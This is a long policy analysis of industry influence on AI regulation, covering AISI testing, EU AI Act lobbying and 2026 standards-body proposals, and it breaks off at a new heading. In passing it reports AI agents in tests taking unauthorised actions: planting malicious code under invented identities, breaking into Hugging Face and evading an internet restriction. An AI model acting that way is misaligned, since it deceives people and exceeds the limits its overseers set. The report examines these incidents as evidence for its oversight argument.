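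The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A policy for a fast-moving technology has to change, and Anthropic at least records its changes. Stelling and colleagues complain that, without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

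A government that had held back a law because of the pledge to pause would have ended up with neither the law nor the pledge. There is no evidence that Britain relied on this pledge alone, so the withdrawal does not establish capture. It does weaken the claim that such policies can replace a statute, and Anthropic itself does not defend that claim. Its new policy says the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation.

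### The model that AISI did not see

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving AISI access, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. It came closest to doing so in its release post, where it said that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company had not answered ITPro's request for comment, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British government did not criticise Anthropic and said that AISI continued to work closely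 with the company.

American policy is a plausible cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to the previous models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakened the evidence and cooperation needed for a shared crisis. However, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) points out that AISI was still allowed to test Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations after a government review.

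Problems in AISI's own tests are another possible cause. In August the institute reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. The company has not said that the pause is why AISI missed Mythos 5.1, but the timing is consistent with that explanation.

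Anthropic did not clearly break any promise. The companies at Bletchley had agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing, which need not mean testing by AISI or before release. According to its *System Card*, Anthropic conducted most evaluations of Mythos 5.1 internally, but it also used outside testers and says their findings contributed to its launch decision.

AISI lost time and access to a less restricted version of the model. On the same day, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with more safeguards. Researchers could study Fable 5.1 after its release, but by then any serious fault would already have reached users. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, told his followers that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth", TNW reports. He is right about AISI's legal powers, though the remark is unfair to its research.

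TNW suggested waiting for the next launch to see whether this was an exception, but the White House's request to withhold models from AISI soon made that comparison harder. Anthropic's relationship with AISI did continue. On 23 October Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its investigation of how Mythos 5 had behaved in AISI's tests, alongside an independent report on AISI's website.

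### Testing, repairs and pauses that no British law required

Mythos 5.1 was an exception to several years of cooperation. When Hersey wrote in September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with government testers in Britain and the United States. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, AISI received a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. The repeated access gave the government an independent measure of how quickly a dangerous capability was growing.

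Outside testing has also led to repairs. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had looked for ways around the safeguards. The company changed its defences as a result. After the unauthorised actions of 2026, it tightened containment and monitoring. In simulations that Anthropic designed and ran itself, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The improvement is large, but the company warns that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. A 30 percent rate is also a good reason for independent testing.

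Voluntary frameworks have influenced both companies and legislators. Anthropic says its policy prompted it to develop filters, activated in May 2025, that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. California, New York and the EU have since made some of these practices compulsory. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer that violates its own framework in California can be fined up to $1 million, though it is still unclear what counts as a violation. These laws give companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but may also encourage them to write less demanding ones.

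The best evidence for the voluntary approach is that developers halted or delayed some of their own work in the second half of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

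OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

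These decisions probably cost a lot of money, and no regulator is known to have ordered them. They show that a developer will sometimes slow down for safety while its competitors continue. They are better evidence than a published framework because companies made them when caution was expensive.

The pauses are weaker evidence that pledges work. Most followed incidents that had already reached outside organisations or become public, whereas a safety threshold is meant to stop a company before that happens. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to that aim because it followed internal tests and preceded release. The companies also chose when to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' accounts of both.

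When the companies paused, the European Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, and American and British politicians were calling for legislation. Nobody outside the companies knows how much this influenced them. If it influenced them a lot, the pauses are partly evidence that the threat of binding rules works, and companies might pause less often if a government ruled out legislation.

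## Industry influence on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU passed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024, so developers could no longer avoid legislation on frontier AI there. They had opportunities to try to soften the rules while legislators negotiated the Act, while experts drafted the code of practice, and when the EU amended the Act in 2026.

This lobbying is better documented than the Bletchley summit. Journalists and campaigners have obtained position papers and records of meetings, many through freedom of information requests, so we can compare what companies asked for with what they got. Much of this material comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group's documents are more useful than its conclusions, because it is quick to treat a rule that matches a company's request as proof that lobbying produced the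 rule.

### What developers must do

The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as amended to July 2026, lists four duties for developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. They must document how they trained and tested the model and show this to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

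The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations), as the law firm Steptoe explains. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to reach that threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. This matters because a more efficient training method might produce a dangerous model with less computation.

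Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once a company's turnover exceeds €500 million. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

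### From a legal duty to a detailed measure

The Act states its duties briefly. Article 53, for example, requires a copyright policy but specifies little about its contents. The code turns this duty into five measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). One measure is to identify and comply with rights reservations when crawling the web. It has five points, including that a signatory's crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated programs may visit. An official can check whether a crawler follows robots.txt much more easily than whether a policy is adequate.

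Developers can take part at every stage of this process:

1. Parliament and national governments agree on the legal duty. Developers lobby both, as well as the Commission.
2. Independent experts break the duty down into measures. Developers comment on drafts and attend workshops.
3. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decide whether the code is adequate. Developers have no vote, but a voluntary code is of little use if they refuse to sign it.
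4. Signatories apply the code. They discuss how to do so in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office.
5. Standards bodies write a European standard that eventually replaces the code. Developers' employees sit on the committees.

### OpenAI's white paper of 2022

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat these models as "high-risk", which would have made them subject to strict transparency and human oversight requirements.

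In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", though people could use the model in high-risk ways. Time published the white paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals to call for AI regulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the company was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate".

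Leufer's summary is a little harsh, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants, and rules designed for recruitment software make little sense when it is writing a poem. But the argument also suited OpenAI, because accepting it would leave most of the compliance work to the often smaller companies that build products on its models.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a compromise that created a separate category of "foundation models" instead of treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Developers of foundation models would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category. Perrigo reported that several of the company's requests had reached the "final text", but this was only Parliament's position, which it then spent months negotiating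 with national governments.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three-country paper

Companies had far more access to these negotiations than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials reported for 2023, 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of provisions. Parliament wanted developers to involve independent experts in assessing their models, and Microsoft wanted to remove references to those experts. Microsoft also wanted to exempt foundation models that were not on the market.

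The large American companies did not always agree. In October 2023 Microsoft argued that the Act should focus only on the most capable foundation models, while Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for those models.

Two European start-ups may have mattered more. The main lobbyist for Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. As a minister in 2022, O had said that Europe needed more regulation, but he now warned that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. The German developer Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, Aleph Alpha insisted that the EU should regulate the applications of AI, not the models themselves.

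In November the three largest member states took much the same position. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Each developer would have to publish a model card with information such as the model's intended use, limitations and safety test results. A governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Legislators could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and failed to correct the problem. A parliamentary official told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war".

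The negotiators reached a deal in December. The table compares the main requests with the Act that followed in 2024.

| Request | Who made it | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | OpenAI | Grants it, with separate duties for these models |
| Do not label AI high-risk because people could mistake its output for human work | OpenAI | Grants it, and relies on disclosure and labelling instead |
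| Exempt tools that merely assist in education and employment | OpenAI | Largely grants it; companies can assess for themselves whether they qualify |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Grants it; developers must test models but need not use outsiders |
| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely grants it |
| Remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | Refuses the removal, but asks only for a summary of training content |
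| Replace legal duties with codes of conduct | France, Germany, Italy | Refuses it |
| Have no stricter tier for the most powerful models | France, Germany, Italy, Google | Refuses it |
| Apply no sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly grants it; fines started a year after the duties |

### Testing the Act for capture

Whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on which earlier text the final Act is compared with. The Act is much stricter for developers of general-purpose models than the 2021 proposal. It is weaker for most models than Parliament's position of June 2023, because only developers of models with systemic risk must address the dangers Parliament had listed. In early 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only model above the computing threshold. But Parliament took its position at the start of a negotiation, and conceding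 part of it may not have harmed the public.

The evidence that companies caused these changes is better than usual. After a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited, the founder of another French start-up wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state act on it the next. He may have been boasting, and he named no provision of the Act. Aleph Alpha's papers also closely match Germany's position.

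But the German and French governments had their own reasons to want light regulation. In April 2023, before the meetings with Aleph Alpha that Corporate Europe Observatory counted, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because of the media attention. France wanted a national competitor to the American developers. Both governments might have opposed Parliament's text even if the start-ups had not lobbied them.

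Some suspected that Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in the company in February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into this. The timing is a good reason to ask but does not prove that the two companies coordinated their lobbying.

Overall, the Act does not meet the test for capture. Legislators created a special tier for the most powerful models, enforced by fines, even though the three largest member states and Google opposed it. Companies very probably weakened particular provisions, but they did not get the self-regulation that would have suited them best. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable". Critics might take this as an admission that industry got its way, but it could equally mean that a binding law need not ruin a small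 developer.

### Who drafted the code

Work on the code began in September 2024. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups, and about 1,000 participants could comment. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, argues that participant numbers were a poor guide to influence. It drew on interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers. Developers had dedicated workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, sources said, never received the promised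 minutes. In their own meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its only dedicated workshop after the third draft, when the organisers said that only minor changes were still possible.

Holding separate workshops was reasonable because the people who train models know best whether a measure would work. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain pointed out that the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society, and called the arrangement a possible compromise. But the other participants could not see the minutes, which neither argument explains.

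The Commission had also hired three outside organisations to help run the process. All had ties to developers, and one of them, the consultancy Wavestone, was helping Microsoft introduce its AI assistant at French companies. Insiders said the contractors organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, thought such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democracy. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that the two campaign groups took their concerns to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

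A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Those claims are hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

### What changed between the drafts

Companies objected strongly to the second draft. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft told governments that it went beyond the Act. The third draft, published in March 2025, was weaker in several places.

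The second draft of the code listed large-scale, illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked in identical wording for it to become optional, and the third draft moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

Copyright was the other main area of dispute. The earlier drafts expected developers to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others, while the third asked them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The third draft also replaced a ban on using a model to infringe copyright with a request for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that it would produce infringing output. The "reasonable efforts" wording would make it much harder for an author to prove that a company broke the code.

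The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. The US government had lobbied against it. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories with the most advanced models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of them, although developers must consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks.

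The companies had resisted external evaluation, but under the final code, developers are expected to have independent outsiders evaluate the most advanced models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. This restored some of the outside scrutiny that Microsoft had wanted to keep out of the Act.

### Who signed, and why Meta refused

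By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

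Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the Act. The refusal is evidence against the claim that developers wrote the code for themselves, because few companies reject rules that place no burden on them. But it is better evidence of Meta's position than of the industry's, since most of the other leading Western developers signed. The Commission's promise of less paperwork and more legal certainty for signatories may have persuaded them.

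The need for signatures also gave developers leverage during drafting. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed away, so officials would concede enough to get them to sign. Meta's refusal to sign shows that officials would not concede whatever a company wanted, though they may still have made fairly large concessions to get the other signatures.

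The discrimination change comes closest to meeting the test for capture. The Act's definition of systemic risk provides an independent standard that expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and policy moved away from it in the direction two large developers had requested. The developers had a serious legal argument, however. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and a simple algorithm can discriminate against job applicants just as well. The chairs may have accepted that argument on its merits, and their internal correspondence would be the best evidence of whether they did.

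If this was corrosive capture, it was weak, because even the softened code was useful. Without the code, developers could have each chosen their own way to comply with the Act, and outsiders would have had less to check each developer's compliance against.

### Who sits on the standards committees

A European standard will eventually carry more legal weight than the code. A company that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

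JTC21, the committee responsible for AI standards, belongs to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members, 55 percent of whom came from companies (54) or consultancies (24). Only 9 percent came from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four members, and Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. The consultants make corporate representation harder to count, because there is little transparency about whom they represent. Interviewees described experts who backed the same point and turned out to be working for the same large company.

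These figures show that industry has access, and they are a good reason to require consultants to name their clients. They cannot show that a standard is too weak. Much of the committee's work also concerns high-risk uses of AI rather than frontier models.

### The delays of 2026

In July 2025, companies were pressing the Commission to postpone the Act, and it said it would not do so at that time, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Four months later, it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

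The amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. They delayed the duties for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments also ban AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

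Industry had asked for a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with lobbying papers. The trade association DigitalEurope, for example, wanted the high-risk rules delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant standards appeared, while Meta wanted to pause the Act's implementation and enforcement.

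For the capture test, the original timetable is a clear standard for what legislators thought the public needed. Policy moved away from it, and job applicants screened by an algorithm must now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. The industry lobbied to postpone these rules on the uses of AI, which fits poorly with its earlier position. OpenAI, Microsoft and Aleph Alpha had all argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models, and the EU partly agreed.

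Causation is less clear. The standards were late, and companies can reasonably object to having to meet requirements before anyone has explained how. Company employees make up 38 percent of the committee that writes the standards, so companies could in theory benefit from a delay they helped to cause, but there is no evidence that they held up the work. Smaller companies also had reason to want relief. The German AI Association (2026) welcomed the package as a correction for start-ups and smaller firms, and cited the Commission's estimate that it would save up to €5 billion by 2029. The Commission had also made competitiveness a priority, and the Trump administration was pushing for a delay. Any of these pressures might have been enough without the large developers, so the charge of capture remains unproven here too.

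The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had asked legislators to pause these too, until at least August 2028. Legislators refused, and the Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. If developers had captured the EU's rules on frontier AI, this is the request they would have been most likely to win. They have kept trying, and in September 2026 some of them called for industry-led rules at EU level.

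### Models that never leave the company

The Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. This exclusion attracted much less lobbying, but it may be the Act's most serious weakness for frontier safety. Huijts, writing on the Platform Law Blog in September 2026, concluded that it might leave incidents in controlled testing environments outside the rules. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

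The Act arguably covers some risks that arise before a model is released, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale or use (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). If a company trains a model, lets it escape during testing and releases it a month later, the Commission could say that the company neglected a risk from development. The argument is much weaker if the company never releases the model. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, states that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the escaped model broke into other people's systems, the victims might well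 say that their rights were affected and that this exclusion should not apply.

The gap matters more as developers do more with unreleased models. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, which spared European users one set of risks. But a company can keep using a shelved model internally, where the Act's duties are least certain to apply.

The exemption matches what Microsoft requested in 2023, but that is weak evidence that Microsoft caused it. EU product law usually starts to apply when a product reaches the market, the Commission's 2021 proposal already followed that pattern, and universities also have good reasons to want research exempted.

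The Commission had only sent questions by early December 2026, but it may soon have to take a position. If it opens the cases that Bloomberg expects, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably rely on the research exemption. If they succeed, legislators could apply the safety duties to any model whose training passes the 10^25 threshold, whether or not the developer intends to release it. Few universities could afford to train a model of that size, so academic research would lose very little.

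## The industry's own proposals of 2026

When the EU wrote its rules, developers mostly tried to change what officials had drafted. In 2026 several developers put forward their own proposals, ranging from a federal agency with legal power to block a model to an unenforced list of principles launched at Buckingham Palace. The proposals differ in who writes the rules, who tests the models, who pays, who can stop a release and whether any of it is backed by law.

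Most of the proposals are for the United States, but Britain and the EU use the same companies' models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want America to set the terms for a body with international reach. They prefer this to a patchwork of state rules or rival national regimes. Those rivals could include AISI and the EU's AI Office.

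### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed that the United States set up a standards body, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry, to examine the most advanced models before release. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

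The body would choose benchmarks, and any model scoring above a threshold on them would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were open. Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

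At first, developers would voluntarily share models "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests were shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew serious enough. But until the tests became compulsory, nobody could stop a release. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company could comply by sharing its model two days before launch.

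Developers would help write the early tests. Later, the body would build its own "held-out" tests, which developers have not seen and so cannot train a model to pass. This order makes some sense, since a new organisation would know less about the models than their developers do. But Hassabis sets no date for the change, and the money for the independent tests would have to come from the companies whose models are being tested.

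The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day, according to the South African news site TechCentral. They had a recent reason to want clearer rules. In June, the US commerce secretary put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or playbook. Companies and their customers could plan more easily around a published test. But Washington would keep its export-control powers, and a determined administration could still ignore the test results.

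TechCentral complains that the plan gives African governments no voice in a body that would decide which models reach them. The plan doesn't reserve a seat for Britain or the EU either, which is a serious drawback given that the White House asked two developers in September to withhold their models from AISI.

### A standards authority without government oversight

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

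Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a standards body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). As of 28 September, its enforcement powers were still undefined and the working group was considering candidates for chief executive. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

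Google DeepMind and Anthropic also argued for industry-led safety standards in the EU that month. According to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), they said that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom". The AI Act already puts legal duties on both companies. If the Commission kept the final say on whether an industry standard was good enough, this would be co-regulation, much like the present code of practice. If it had to accept whatever the companies agreed, those duties would become much weaker without any change to the Act's text.

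### Developers who ask for a law

In a June essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, TechCentral reports. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. His November outline for legislation kept the blocking power and included a possible waiting period.

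OpenAI's Sam Altman supported Hassabis's plan and had called for an international forum led by the United States. In September he told the UN Security Council that frontier AI needed national and international standards, according to Stan.

The developers disagree about "who holds the authority", according to Axios, as quoted by TechCentral. For anyone worried about capture, this matters more than most of what they agree on. Under Amodei's plan, a developer that wants to release a model against the testers' advice has to persuade a public official, whereas under the Standards Authority it might only have to persuade a body it helped to found, or might not have to persuade anyone.

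### The Dumfries House Principles

In September King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his charity's base in Scotland. On 4 December he hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the ten principles that resulted. The companies that took part included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, ran the discussions and published the principles.

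Some of the principles are very general, such as that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Others are more pointed, such as that "technical power confers no right to govern" and that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty must remain with humans, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself and attacks on critical systems. It says that developers and businesses that deploy AI should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

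Reports differ on what the companies did. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* says they agreed to the principles. The Reuters report *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says only that the guidelines were "developed with" them. Freedom Bunker adds that none of the companies formally signed, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the text has no list of signatories. These accounts can all be true, because the companies helped to draft the principles and sent representatives to the launch, which royal sources called voluntary support, but no company appears to have signed a commitment.

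The Ditchley Foundation does not present the text as regulation. IT-Online (2026), which closely follows the launch announcement, reports that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system" and that the principles came out of confidential discussions. Without drafts or minutes, outsiders cannot tell whether a company had a stricter sentence removed. Companies may have had little reason to object, because the principles carry no penalties and no duty to report.

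The table compares four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with developers' help on early tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market | Federal oversight; compulsory tests possible later |
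| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The body, founded by three developers | Probably auditors it certifies | Probably the developers | Undefined in September | None |
| Amodei's agency | Congress and the agency | Outside testers | Unclear | The agency | A statute |
| Dumfries House Principles | Companies and others, through a charity | Nobody | Not applicable | Nobody | None |

### FINRA with and without its supervisor

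Hassabis and the planners of the Standards Authority both took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for their clients. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how FINRA works and wants Congress to create an equivalent for AI.

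A brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules for its member firms, inspects the firms and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, suspend it or permanently ban it from the business. Industry fees pay for this work through a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of FINRA's own supervisor.

That supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator. FINRA needs the SEC's approval for a major rule. The SEC decides after public comment, and the process often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. A firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts.

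Without the SEC and the laws behind it, most of this would disappear. A company that disliked a rule could leave, or never join. Elon Musk's xAI was already the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group, when Thomas wrote in April. A banned company could go on selling its models. No outsider could strike down a rule that favoured the founders. Industry funding and industry-drafted rules would remain, and these are the features of FINRA that most worry its critics.

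Industry funding is more dangerous when the companies that provide it can leave. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can offend almost any one of them without risking much of its budget. If three developers funded a standards authority equally, it would lose a third of its budget if one left, and an examiner who wanted to fail that developer's new model would know this.

A private authority would have some power, because banks, hospitals and government departments could refuse to buy models without its certificate, and members could sign contracts that impose penalties. But buyers protect their own interests, and a hospital has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone attack a power station.

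A scandal in 1994 shows why the supervisor matters. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their margins wide at investors' expense. The industry's self-regulator had not stopped them. The SEC forced it to add more outsiders, including members of the public, to its governing board.

Supervision does not always work. The SEC and FINRA both missed Bernie Madoff's decades-long fraud. The Tech Trenches blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* also cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013. He found 18 sanctioned investment bankers, none of them punished for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called the self-regulation of investment bankers a failure, though few sanctions could also mean few offences.

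Thomas accepts that capture is a risk but thinks the AI version would be easier to watch, because it might have a dozen members instead of thousands. He concedes that each member would have far more political influence than an ordinary broker. To balance this, he would add independent directors, whistleblower protection and a new federal agency with the final say over rules and penalties. Those additions make his proposal much closer to Amodei's than to the Standards Authority, although all three are described as industry plans.

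### Agreements to slow down

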